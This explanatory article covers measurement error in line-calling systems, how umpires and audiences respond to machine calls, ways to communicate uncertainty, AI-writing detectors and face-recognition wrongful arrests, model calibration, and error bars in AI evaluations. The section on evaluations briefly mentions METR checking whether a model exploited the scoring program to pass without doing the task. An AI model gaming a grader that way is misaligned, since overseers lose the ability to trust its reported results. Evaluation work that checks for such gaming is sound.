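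Replying to Collins, Royce (2012) pointed out that referees "have to decide rather than discover what to do", though they decide partly by discovering what happened. A tracking system can help with the discovery. In the Manchester derby of September 2026, for example, Manchester City's Enzo Fernández was clearly offside, as Defector reported, but the officials still had to decide whether he had interfered with play.

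Collins and Bordner disagree less than they appear to. IFAB could adopt Collins's definition for football, and a quick replay would then be an accurate way to apply it, because the law would be about what people can see. Under the present law, a VAR who allowed a goal because the replay looked level would be making the wrong decision if the scorer was measured at 30 cm offside.

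## How officials, players and viewers respond to machine calls

Collins and his critics disagree partly about how people react to machine calls. Researchers have measured some of those reactions, most thoroughly in tennis, where Hawk-Eye recorded each ball's landing point whether or not anyone disputed the call.

### Why players challenge

In *Perceptual uncertainty and line-call challenges in professional tennis* (2008), George Mather, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, analysed challenges from 2006 and 2007 to find out whether players challenge line calls because they saw the ball differently or for tactical reasons. According to Dolgin, in *Game, set, matching umpire calls in tennis*, 246 players made 1,473 challenges, 94% of them on balls within about 10 cm of a line. That is about 1,385 challenges, so the 1,380 that Collins and Evans cited are probably the ones in that band.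 Based on the shares that Mather gave Collins and Evans, about 180 of these balls landed within 5 mm of the line and about 345 within 10 mm.

Mather simulated a ball landing near a line while a player and a line judge each saw its position with a random, normally distributed error. Whenever the two disagreed, the simulated player challenged. The simulated challenges closely matched the pattern of real ones, so ordinary limits of eyesight can explain most disputes. Mather estimated that people's judgements of where the ball bounced were uncertain by less than 40 mm, and that line judges were more reliable than players. As Kolbinger and Lames (2017) explain in *Scientific approaches to technological officiating aids in game sports*, the estimate that officials misjudge 8.2% of balls within 100 mm of a line is a prediction from this model, not a count of actual errors.

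The study is partly circular because Mather used Hawk-Eye's measurements as the truth. This hardly affects the estimate of human error. If a judge's errors have a standard deviation of 20 mm, adding Hawk-Eye's 4.5 mm raises the total only to 20.5 mm. It matters much more for the balls closest to the line. If Hawk-Eye misplaces about 30% of the balls within 5 mm of the line, as estimated earlier, a line judge who never made a mistake would still be marked wrong on about 30% of them. Human errors do peak within 5 mm, but Hawk-Eye's own errors cause part of the measured peak.

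Players differed widely in how often they challenged. One top-ten player made seven challenges in 15 tournaments and another made 52, according to the University of Sussex (2008). Luke Aggas, then Hawk-Eye's director of tennis, said in 2015 that officials had at first been "nervous they were going to be shown up", as Ingenia reported.

### Umpires who know they can be overruled

Aggas's remark suggests that officials might change how they make calls once a machine can expose their mistakes. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues tested this in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (2024, revised November 2026). They could compare officials' calls with and without the threat of review because Hawk-Eye was already recording bounces at some tournaments before players could challenge calls.

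Their data cover 99,337 points from 698 men's singles matches on surfaces other than clay. Of these matches, 109 came from seven tournaments without review and 589 from 28 tournaments with it. The researchers had no direct record of most calls, so they inferred them from what happened next. For example, if Hawk-Eye measured a player's shot as out but the player won the point, they counted a wrong "in" call. They checked video of 43 matches and found that their method had matched 4.9% of the challenges to the wrong point.

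The clearest change with review was that officials became more willing to call the closest balls in. Before review, they made wrong "in" calls on about 25% of balls that landed up to 20 mm out. With review, the figure was 8.6 percentage points higher, after adjusting for differences between the matches. For balls up to 20 mm inside the line, wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 points.

Almog and colleagues favour the explanation that the two mistakes have different consequences. When an official wrongly calls a ball "in" during a rally, a successful challenge gives the point to the challenger. A wrong "out" call stops the rally. If a challenge reverses it, the chair umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, which may start another argument.

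On balls within 100 mm of a line, challenges corrected 33.8% of wrong "in" calls but 21.6% of wrong "out" calls, so the chance of being corrected would have pushed officials toward calling close balls out. If they were instead trying to avoid wrong "out" calls, they probably cared more about how unpleasant a reversal was than about how likely it was.

Officials may also have learned from the machine. Before review, they called "in" on 42.8% of balls landing within 20 mm of the line, and with review they did so on 49.0%. If equal numbers of these balls landed on either side of the line, officials miscalled about 39% of those just inside and 25% of those just outside before review, and about 35% and 34% with it. Officials who kept seeing Hawk-Eye reverse their "out" calls may have realized they were calling too many balls out.

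After Hawk-Eye reversed a call, umpires shifted their later close calls in the same match away from the mistake it had corrected, and they shifted further when the wrong call had been "out". Almog and colleagues accept that their data cannot separate the effects of embarrassment, learning and the wish to avoid a second argument. A senior official told them that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in.

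The before-and-after comparison has weaknesses. Tournaments did not adopt review at random, and only seven provided data without it. Among events observed both with and without review, the shift was about a third smaller and no longer statistically significant. The researchers also treated Hawk-Eye's measurements as correct, as Mather did. Given the error rates above, if later calibrations had placed balls about 4 mm further out than earlier ones, officials who had not changed would have seemed to call more balls in. This problem is less likely to affect the shifts within matches, because Hawk-Eye's calibration would normally stay the same throughout a match.

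Total errors changed less. The table gives the unadjusted figures per 100 balls that landed within 100 mm of a line:

| | Wrongly called in | Wrongly called out | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without review | 5.6 | 8.3 | 13.9 |
| With review, officials' first calls | 6.2 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| With review, after challenges | 4.1 | 4.9 | 9.0 |

After adjustment, officials' first calls were wrong 1.1 percentage points less often overall when review was available. The standard error was 0.8 points, so the difference could be chance. Officials made fewer mistakes on balls 20 to 100 mm from the line, but their error rate rose by 7.3 percentage points on serves within 20 mm, which travel much faster than other shots.

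The abstract of the paper's earlier version, *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes* (2024), stated that umpires lowered their overall mistake rate, and The Economist's *What tennis reveals about AI's impact on human behaviour* reported 8% fewer mistakes. The 1.1-point drop in the new version is also about 8% of the starting rate, but the researchers now conclude only that they found no sign of officials becoming less accurate. That is still useful, because people often worry that workers will take less care when a machine can catch their errors.

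The first row of the table also suggests that line judges made more errors than Mather's model predicted, with 13.9% of calls wrong instead of 8.2%. The model may underestimate their error rate, or the researchers may have inferred some calls incorrectly from later play.

Challenges corrected little more than a quarter of the officials' mistakes, although players very rarely ran out of challenges. About nine calls in every 100 remained wrong. By the earlier estimate for a mean error of 3.6 mm, a machine making every call would have got about two in every 100 wrong. This difference is a better argument for live electronic calling than the overturned calls that spectators saw, because nobody challenged most of the mistakes that live calling prevents.

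Baseball umpires may also be adjusting their calls. Almog and colleagues cite two 2026 studies of Major League Baseball's new challenge system. One found that umpires can change their threshold for calling a strike mid-game if one side puts more pressure on them with its challenges. The other found that umpires briefly adjust their calls on close pitches after a reversal.

### What players and fans think

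Early opinions of Hawk-Eye were mostly favorable. In 2007, Scientific American's *Tennis Hawkeye* reported that many top players liked it because it made calls more accurate, that umpires felt it took some pressure off them, and that fans seemed to enjoy the drama of a challenge.

Players were more divided about live calling when Wimbledon adopted it in 2025. Some liked having calls that were "black and white", according to TNT Sports' *'Wimbledon should never change any rule'* (2025). Others distrusted it, and the system did make mistakes. Two days after the missed calls in Pavlyuchenkova's match, it wrongly called a fault in the middle of a rally between Taylor Fritz and Karen Khachanov. Besides questioning its accuracy, Khachanov said that without line judges the courts seemed too big and players felt lonely, according to RNZ's *I prefer line umpires, says Khachanov, after another Wimbledon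 error* (2025).

Everyone can see the error when the system misses a call or announces a "fault" in mid-rally. A player's complaint about a call decided by a few millimetres is much weaker evidence of an error. A player whose judgements scatter by 20 mm would be right about a ball 5 mm from the line only about 60% of the time, much less often than Hawk-Eye. But the system's own measurements cannot settle a complaint about their accuracy, and when Emma Raducanu called some rulings "dodgy", nobody had a second measurement to compare them with.

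There is less evidence about spectators. Kolbinger and Lames found 23 studies of officiating technology published up to 2016, and none examined how the technology had affected the opinions of players, fans or anyone else involved. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy Capgemini, reported by Fortune (2026), 70% of sports fans wanted real-time match data, but more than half worried that too much technology makes watching live sport less authentic. Neither result measures whether fans believe the calls, since someone could think Hawk-Eye nearly perfect and still miss the line judges.

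Some designers expect a graphic to settle doubts. *Automatic Shuttlecock Fall Detection System in or out of a Court* describes a badminton system that shows its results as an animation, which its designers wrote "prevents discussions and doubts" when the camera image is blurred or something partly hides the shuttlecock. The software alone was right in only 62% of cases, so a human operator confirms every decision. The umpire also receives the original images, which is a good safeguard, but the audience sees an animation meant to convince them even when those images are unclear.

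### Does stating uncertainty cost trust?

Broadcasters might worry that an error band would make people stop trusting the technology. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports tests of this fear with news statistics, in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers.

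In the first study, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global temperature. One group saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Another saw the figure with a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". The third saw the figure with a statement that there was some uncertainty and it could be somewhat higher or lower. Everyone then rated how much they trusted the number and the people who wrote the report.

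Adding either a range or a vague sentence made people see the number as less certain, but only the vague sentence clearly reduced trust. Across all four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by a small amount, 0.15 standard deviations, while the vague sentence lowered it by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the source.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the comparison in the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. They showed 10,519 people in 12 countries an estimate that 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care, either alone, with a range of 10% to 34%, or with a vague sentence. A second study, of 2,309 people in Britain, used current and forecast deaths. The average ratings, out of seven, were:

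| Study | What people rated | Figure alone | With a range | With a vague sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van der Bles and colleagues, first experiment | The number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| | The source | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |
| Kerr and colleagues, 12 countries | The number | 4.28 | 4.13 | 4.02 |
| | The source | 4.67 | 4.61 | 4.55 |
| Kerr and colleagues, Britain | The number | 4.12 | 4.23 | 3.76 |

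Kerr and colleagues found that showing a range never lowered trust much, but they found no case in which admitting uncertainty raised it. A broadcaster should therefore not expect viewers to trust it more for being open about uncertainty.

Some people may have trusted the number as much as before because they ignored the range. In the British study, people who saw the range rated the number as no more uncertain than people who saw the number alone. In an experiment by van der Bles and colleagues with unemployment figures, people noticed the range, but halving or doubling its width made no significant difference to how uncertain the number seemed.

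In another of their experiments, people trusted a figure followed by a range about as much as a figure alone, but they trusted "116,000 (±99,000)" less, although it gives the same information as the range. Adding only the word "estimated" did not affect trust or make the number seem less certain.

Older research is more concerning. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes studies of environmental risks in which between 25% and 49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. In small focus groups about breast cancer screening, a confidence interval confused women with less education and lowered their trust. People can therefore react strongly in opposite directions even when the average effect is near zero.

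### From news figures to line calls

Of these experiments, the one on the BBC website is the closest to a tennis call. The article reported that unemployment had risen to 3.9% from 3.8%, and some readers also saw a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. That range includes the old figure, so unemployment might not have risen, just as a ball measured 1 mm in might have been out. Readers who saw the range thought the figure was less certain, but they trusted it and the statisticians about as much as other readers did. However, the researchers asked about the rate itself, not whether it had risen, while a sports audience cares mainly about which side of the line the ball was on.

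The results help to choose between the captions that Collins and Evans suggested. A general "health warning" that the replay is only a calculation resembles the vague sentence, which reduced trust the most. A best estimate in millimetres followed by a likely range resembles the format that reduced it the least. Drawing the range on the replay might work better than text, because viewers may ignore the width of a range in a sentence but could see whether a drawn band crosses the line. Both teams tested only text, however, and neither tested a statement such as "59% likely to be right", which is closer to the confidence figures that some AI systems give.

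Partisanship may be less of a problem than broadcasters fear. In an experiment on migration statistics, people with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the figures less from the start, but stating the uncertainty did not affect them differently from anyone else. Supporters of a losing player could behave in the same way, or they might seize on a 41% chance of error because they have a motive that readers of migration statistics lack.

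A trial with sports audiences would therefore need to include supporters of both sides and show them both clear and close calls. It would also need a better measure of success than trust alone, because viewers should trust a 1 mm call less than a 10 cm call. A caption that left them equally confident in both would have failed, even if they liked it.

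## Reporting doubt in a single AI verdict

A tennis viewer loses nothing by believing a 1 mm call, because the umpire has already awarded the point. Teachers, doctors and police officers, however, must decide how to act on an AI system's verdict. If the display leaves out the margin of error, a teacher may punish the wrong person, or a police officer may arrest them.

An AI system reaches a verdict much as a line-calling system does. Software that looks for machine-written text estimates how much an essay resembles a language model's output and flags the essay if the estimate passes a threshold. Face-recognition software converts a photograph into a set of numbers called a template, scores its similarity to each template in a database, and lists the closest faces. Systems that read medical scans or moderate social media posts also turn a score into a yes or no. A language model that answers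 a question has no visible threshold. It produces a likely answer in fluent prose, which usually doesn't show how close the model came to giving a different one.

### Two verdicts that people acted on

In November 2024 Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York State, got zero for an essay. Turnitin, a service that checks students' work, had given it an AI score of 100%. Newby denied using AI to write it and sent in results from two other detectors, both showing a 0% chance of AI writing. The university found him responsible anyway and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop.

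Newby's professor then told him by email that he had expected the academic integrity office to decide for itself. When Newby appealed, the official who had issued the finding turned him down, saying the professor's evidence met the university's standards. The professor and the office had each relied on the other to check the verdict, much as the VAR at Villa Park had relied on the referee's silent watch.

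In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026), Judge Randy Sue Marber annulled the finding. She held that the professor's email undermined the accusation, that the university had denied Newby an adviser, and that it had ignored the two other detectors. She did not rule on how accurate any detector is, and the case never established how much help, if any, Newby had from software.

Robert Dillon's case, in Florida, was much more serious. The American Civil Liberties Union represents him, and its *First Amended Complaint* (2026) gives his side. In November 2023 a man tried to lure a child away from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. A police officer photographed a screen showing the surveillance film, in which the suspect's face was partly in shadow and turned from the camera. A sergeant at the sheriff's office ran pictures of about this quality through face-recognition software and reported that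 Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away, was "a 93% match on facial features". The complaint alleges that the sergeant added no caveat and did not say how many other faces the search had returned.

The investigating officer copied the 93% figure into his application for an arrest warrant. He left out that the restaurant manager had described the suspect as a regular customer, and that a search of licence-plate readers had found neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county. He also left out that Dillon had denied everything in a telephone call and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose. Police arrested Dillon in August 2024. Prosecutors later dropped the charges, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026).

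The application did mention that the manager had picked Dillon out of six photographs and had written that she was completely sure. Her choice was weaker evidence than it looked, because the software had chosen Dillon for his resemblance to the man in the film, and a witness who remembered that man would naturally choose him too. The formula for combining a machine's call with an umpire's works only if their errors are independent, and the software's and the manager's were not. Suppose a witness picks the guilty man 70% of the time, and picks an innocent man with an ordinary face one time in six. Her choice then raises an even chance of guilt to 81%. If the innocent man is a lookalike whom she would pick 60% of the time, it raises the chance only to 54%.

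Both cases depended on a percentage that was easy to mistake for the chance that the verdict was right. Turnitin's score is the share of the text that its software attributes to AI, and the 93% measured how close two templates were. In Reno, Nevada, an officer told Jason Killinger that a casino's software had found a "100% match" between him and someone the casino had banned. Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability* reported that fingerprints later showed he was a different person.

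### Twenty true cases in a thousand

When a detector flags an essay, the teacher wants to know the chance that it is machine-written. That chance depends on how accurate the detector is and on the share of essays that are machine-written, which statisticians call the base rate.

Suppose a detector catches 90% of machine-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If a university runs it on 1,000 essays, of which 20 are machine-written, it will flag 18 of those 20 and about 10 of the other 980. About 35% of the accused students will have done nothing wrong, even though the detector flags only 1% of honest essays.

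In general, with a base rate *b*, a catch rate *s* and a false-flag rate *f*:

chance that a flag is right = *bs* ÷ (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

| Share of essays that are machine-written | Flags that are right, 1% false-flag rate | Flags that are right, 2% false-flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48% | 31% |
| 2% | 65% | 48% |
| 5% | 83% | 70% |
| 20% | 96% | 92% |

The tennis estimates avoided this problem because balls land just inside a line about as often as just outside it. Universities don't know what share of their essays are machine-written. Mount Royal University's *Advisory* describes a 2026 paper in which Bassett and colleagues used the same 90% detection rate and 1% false-positive rate. They concluded that a flag could be right less than half the time or more than 95% of the time, depending on how many students used AI. By the formula, the first happens when fewer than about 1.1% of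 essays are machine-written and the second when more than about 17% are.

Washington State University cancelled its contract for Turnitin's AI detector in February 2026. In the memo announcing this, *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software*, Davis (2026) calculated that a 1% false-flag rate on the 148,547 pieces of work checked in autumn 2024 would mean about 1,485 wrong flags. That assumes students wrote all the work without AI. If a fifth were machine-written, there would be about 1,190 wrong flags, and with a 90% catch rate about 96% of all flags would be right. A teacher who checked a few flags would then think the detector excellent, even though it had wrongly flagged more than a thousand pieces of work in a single term.

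Davis noted that some studies had found higher false-flag rates for students who are neurodivergent or who have English as a second language. A detector with an overall false-flag rate of 1% could wrongly flag 5% of essays from such a group, if the group made up a tenth of students and the rate for everyone else were about 0.6%. If 20 in every 1,000 essays were machine-written, a flag on an essay from that group would be right about 27% of the time. Newby is autistic, but the court did not discuss whether that affected his score. Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* reports that Britain's student complaints body faulted a university for not considering whether Turnitin might be less reliable for a non-native speaker.

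Searching a large database of faces has the same problem on a larger scale. The ACLU blames Dillon's arrest on a statewide system that held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. If the software wrongly rated one unrelated face in a million as a close match, each search would return about 38 pictures of the wrong people, even when the suspect was not in the database.

### Confidence that means what it says

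A system could report its own estimate of the chance that its answer is right. This estimate is useful if the system is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct.

Testers usually summarise calibration as the expected calibration error. They sort the answers into groups by stated confidence, find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share that were right, and average the gaps:

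expected calibration error = Σ (*n* ÷ *N*) × |share right − average confidence|

Here *n* is the number of answers in a group and *N* the total. Take an invented system that answers 100 questions:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Share right | Coverage, answering only at this confidence or above | Error rate among those answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 90% | 40% | 10% |
| 75% | 30 | 70% | 70% | 19% |
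| 55% | 20 | 55% | 90% | 24% |
| 35% | 10 | 50% | 100% | 27% |

The gaps are 5, 5, 0 and 15 percentage points. Their average, weighted by the number of answers in each group, is the expected calibration error, which here is 5 points. Like a tracking system's mean error, this figure doesn't show the direction of the errors or the size of the largest ones. It also depends on how the testers group the answers. Confidence can be uninformative even when the figure is low. The system got 73 of the 100 answers right, so if it had reported 73% confidence in every answer, its expected calibration error would be zero, but nobody could tell which answers to check.

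The last two columns of the table show the effect of abstention, which means declining to give a verdict when the evidence is too weak. Coverage is the share of cases in which the system gives a verdict. By answering only when it is 95% confident, the system cuts its error rate from 27% to 10%, but it leaves the other 60 questions for someone else to decide. Abstention helps only if the system is more often right when it is more confident. If it reported 73% confidence in every answer, it would have no sensible way to choose which questions to decline.

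### Why language models guess

Language models often give a wrong answer when they could have declined to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) attributes this partly to how the models are graded. Most of the influential tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model is only 10% sure of its answer to each of 100 questions, guessing will earn it about 10 points and produce about 90 false statements. It will still rank above a model that answers "I don't know" every time, which makes no false statements but scores zero.

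A grader can remove this incentive by taking points away for wrong answers. Suppose the aim is for the model to answer only when its chance *p* of being right is above some threshold *t*. If a wrong answer costs *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points, then the expected score from answering is:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

The average score is positive only when *p*, the chance that the answer is right, is greater than the threshold *t*. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, and a guess with a 10% chance of being right loses 2.6 points on average.

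Of the leaderboard tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that give none. The argument also depends on developers caring about these scores when they train and select models. Kalai and colleagues pointed out that Google's document describing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model included results from several such tests. This shows that developers advertise the scores, but not how much the scores affect training.

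*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two other explanations for confident mistakes. The first is a mathematical argument by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be right about every input. Even if that is correct, a model could still decline some questions. The second is that developers train models on human ratings, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. If this is a large part of the problem, changing how tests are marked won't be enough, because users would still reward confident answers.

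### What readers make of a model's confidence

Even when a model estimates its own accuracy well, those estimates still have to reach the reader. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured the gap between models' internal confidence and people's confidence in their answers. The study took each model's internal confidence from the probabilities it assigned to its possible answers, or to the judgement that its answer was true. It then showed 301 participants the question and the model's written explanation, without the internal figure, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o.

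In the first experiment, 122 people saw the models' usual explanations and overestimated how often the answers were right. In the second, 179 people saw explanations that the researchers had varied in length and in how certain they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people estimated the model's accuracy more closely and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

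The overestimate may not be the same size in everyday use. The researchers chose questions to spread the models' confidence fairly evenly, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. People used to a chatbot that handles most ordinary questions well could reasonably have expected more. Current models are also far more accurate than these. But neither point accounts for the effect of length, because the researchers varied length themselves.

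Matching the words to the model's confidence works only if that confidence reflects how often the model is right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026), a preregistered study, found that current models are still overconfident on average. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gave more finely graded estimates. Models were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. A model that passed its own confidence on to users would therefore mislead them most on hard questions, where they most need the warning. Developers could correct much of this by adjusting stated confidence to match results on past questions, but the correction would have to differ for easy and hard questions.

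### When there is nothing to film

The ITF can state a tennis line-calling system's error in millimetres because a high-speed camera shows where the ball landed. Many AI verdicts cannot be checked this way.

Some AI verdicts can be checked. Fingerprints settled who Jason Killinger was, and a biopsy can usually settle whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour. It is harder to establish whether AI wrote an essay. Testers can run a detector on essays from before 2022, when few students had a language model to write for them, and count the false flags. But students now write with software that corrects and rephrases their sentences, so the old essays are no longer a fair sample. How much help makes an essay machine-written is also a question of definition, like where the arm begins in an offside decision. Newby's professor reported that Newby admitted using Grammarly, a writing assistant, but denied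 that AI had fabricated the essay.

Content moderation has the least to check its verdicts against. If two trained reviewers checking posts for harassment disagree on a fifth of them, a system's average agreement with the two cannot exceed 90%, because it contradicts one of them on every disputed post. If a company reported that its system was 90% accurate, the figure would measure how often the system agreed with particular people applying a particular policy.

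Unlike Hawk-Eye, AI-text detectors also face people trying to deceive them. Davis described a contest between these detectors and tools that rewrite machine-written text to avoid them. A detector's measured error rate may therefore be out of date within months.

### Ways to show the doubt

Designers can still do better than a bare verdict. A detector's display could replace the single percentage with a range that includes the unknown base rate:

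> This detector flagged the essay as machine-written. In tests, it also flagged 1 in 100 essays that students wrote themselves. If 2 in 100 essays here are machine-written, about 35 in 100 flags are wrong. If 20 in 100 are machine-written, about 4 in 100 flags are wrong.

The experiments on news statistics suggest that giving a numerical range would reduce trust in the detector only slightly. However, a suspicious teacher can pick the second figure. The range is also only as reliable as the test behind it, and it would be wrong for any group of students whom the detector flags more often.

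Another option is a third answer, such as "inconclusive", which would work like umpire's call in cricket. It lowers the error rate among the remaining verdicts, as the table of 100 answers showed. But umpire's call is useful only when the umpire has information that the machine lacks. Davis wrote that regular AI users are better than novices at spotting AI text, but that even experts can wrongly flag 4% or more of human writing. At that rate, an expert who caught all 20 machine-written essays in a batch of 1,000 would also accuse about 39 honest students. Teachers who get an inconclusive result would do better to look at earlier drafts or ask the student about the essay, since these provide a different kind of evidence.

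Giving no verdicts at all also has drawbacks. After Washington State dropped its detector, a forum post, *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*, reported that teaching staff objected to losing it mid-semester without warning. They also worried about substantial unauthorised AI use, especially in online and writing-heavy courses.

An institution can also decide in advance what to do when there is doubt. As with football's 5 cm tolerance, the right default depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other. If failing to act is 20 times worse than acting wrongly, it makes sense to act on a verdict with about a 5% chance of being right, but if acting wrongly is 20 times worse, the chance should be about 95%. A flag that is right 65% of the time therefore easily justifies calling a patient back for a second scan but falls far short of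 justifying a student's punishment.

By default, Washington State doesn't allow a detector's result to be the only evidence against a student. Between 2023 and 2025, its hearing boards ended a third of their cases about AI use with a finding of "not responsible" for this reason. Those students avoided a penalty but still went through an accusation and a hearing. Some of them may have used AI, so this doesn't mean that a third of the flags were wrong.

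Courts are moving towards a similar default for arrests. In November 2026 S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, let Alain Vizcay Osorio sue a detective over an arrest for cheque fraud after a face match. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), he ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective denies wrongdoing, and the ruling only allows the case to continue.

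Dillon's case shows how such a rule can fail. The Jacksonville Beach police already had a written order to treat face matches only as leads, but the complaint alleges that it gave officers no guidance on what counted as corroboration. The officer had a photo lineup, which seemed to corroborate the match but mostly repeated the software's choice. Detroit and Indiana now bar arrests that rest only on a face match followed by a lineup.

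A system that gives no answer can show why. A face search can end without a match because it found nobody similar or because the picture was too poor to use, and only the first is evidence about the suspect. If the software in Florida had rejected photographs of a screen as too poor to search, Dillon's name might never have come up. The training materials for the statewide system say that poor images affect results, but according to the complaint they set no numerical minimum for image quality. A minimum would sometimes reject a picture that could have led to the right person. The reasons shown should be short and drawn from a fixed list, because Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raised people's confidence.

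The person being judged also needs this information. Davis pointed out that Turnitin showed its AI results to instructors but not to students, so students could not dispute a flag before the instructor had seen it.

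## Reporting doubt in AI evaluation results

A student who wants to dispute a flag from an AI-writing detector needs to know how often the detector wrongly flags human writing, and that rate is an estimate. Suppose the detector flagged five of 500 essays that students were known to have written without AI. The measured rate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%. If 2% of essays are machine-written and the detector catches 90% of them, 86% of its flags are correct at the lower end of that interval and 44% at the upper end.

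Companies also use evaluations to choose between AI models, and developers use them to decide whether a new model is safe to release. In each case somebody turns a score into a category, such as "first place" or "safe".

### A two-point lead

Many evaluations of language models are lists of questions with known answers, and the score is the share that the model gets right. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, complained that developers print the best score in bold, often without checking whether luck could explain the lead. Miller, who works at the AI developer Anthropic, proposed treating the questions as a random sample from a much larger set that testers might have asked. The score then has a standard error, which is the standard deviation it would show if testers kept drawing new samples of questions:

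standard error = √(*s*(1 − *s*) ÷ *n*)

Here *s* is the share of right answers and *n* is the number of questions. A model that gets 400 of 500 questions right scores 80%, with a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 3.5 points, on either side of the score.

Suppose a second model scores 82% and goes to the top of the leaderboard. If the two scores were independent, the interval for the 2-point difference would extend 4.9 points either way, so the second model could be anywhere from 2.9 points worse to 6.9 points better.

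This overstates the doubt, because both models answered the same questions. Suppose they were both right or both wrong on 460 of them. On the other 40, only the second model was right 25 times and only the first was right 15 times. If *b* and *c* are those two counts, then:

standard error of the difference = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² ÷ *n*) ÷ *n*

This gives 1.3 points, so the interval shrinks to about 2.5 points either way.

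| Comparison | Measured lead | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 500 questions, scores treated as independent | 2 points | −2.9 to +6.9 |
| 500 questions, compared question by question | 2 points | −0.5 to +4.5 |
| 2,000 questions, compared question by question, same rate of disagreement | 2 points | +0.8 to +3.2 |

A 500-question test doesn't settle which model is better. If two equally good models disagreed on 40 questions, the split would be at least as uneven as 25 to 15 about 15% of the time. Even if the second model were 2 points better, a test of this size would detect the lead only about 35% of the time. Testers would need roughly 1,560 questions to raise that to 80%.

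A long leaderboard involves many such comparisons. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) re-examined the scores of nine models on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. Ranking nine models implies 36 pairwise comparisons, and some of these will look significant by chance. After correcting for this, the paper found that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant.

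### How the test is run

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can get the same question right once and wrong the next time. Testers can ask each question several times and average the results. Miller's example has questions spread evenly from impossible to trivial. On such a test with 500 questions, the interval is 4.4 points either way with one answer per question and 3.1 points with four. Collecting more answers cannot bring it below 2.5 points, because the test still has only 500 questions.

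Some testers instead turn down the model's temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, so that it always gives its most likely answer. Miller advises against this because it can change the score. On a set of true-or-false questions where a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the model would score 67% on average, but 75% if it always gave its more likely answer.

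Related questions cause a larger problem. The multilingual maths test MGSM has 2,500 questions, but these are 250 problems in ten languages, and a model that cannot solve a problem in one language will often fail it in the others. On real results, Miller found a standard error of 1.62 points, against 0.86 if the questions were independent. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the true figure was three times the simple one. If each group has *m* questions and the results within a group have a correlation of *r*, the interval widens by a factor of about:

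√(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

If a test has 100 passages with five questions on each, and answers about the same passage have a correlation of 0.5, accounting for that correlation widens the 95% interval around a score of 80% from ±3.5 points to ±6.1.

Open-ended answers also need a grader, which is often another language model. If the grader rejects 3% of right answers and accepts 2% of wrong ones, a model that answers 80% of questions correctly will score 78%. This matters little if the grader makes the same errors with every model. If it makes them with only one, perhaps because that model formats its answers unusually, they could account for all of another model's two-point lead.

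When an AI model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools, its performance depends on the software that runs it. METR, a research non-profit, tries out this software on a small separate set of tasks before the main test, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Afterwards, METR checks whether the model had a large enough text budget and whether it exploited the scoring program to pass without doing the task. Another careful team could choose different software and get a different score, and an uncertainty interval calculated from one set-up does not include that variation.

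### What evaluators publish

By 2024 a few evaluators gave confidence intervals. Miller credited the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models with doing so, but thought its intervals for reading tests were probably too narrow because the questions were related. Two years later Chandrahas still described reporting a single accuracy figure per model as the dominant practice. Chandrahas gave no count of evaluations that omit an interval, and had some reason to stress the problem because he was introducing software to fix it.

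Some conferences require researchers to say whether they reported error bars. The checklist reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) includes instructions to explain what varied between runs and to make clear whether a bar shows a standard deviation or a standard error. The distinction matters because, on a test of 500 yes-or-no questions, the standard deviation of a single answer is about 22 times the standard error of the score.

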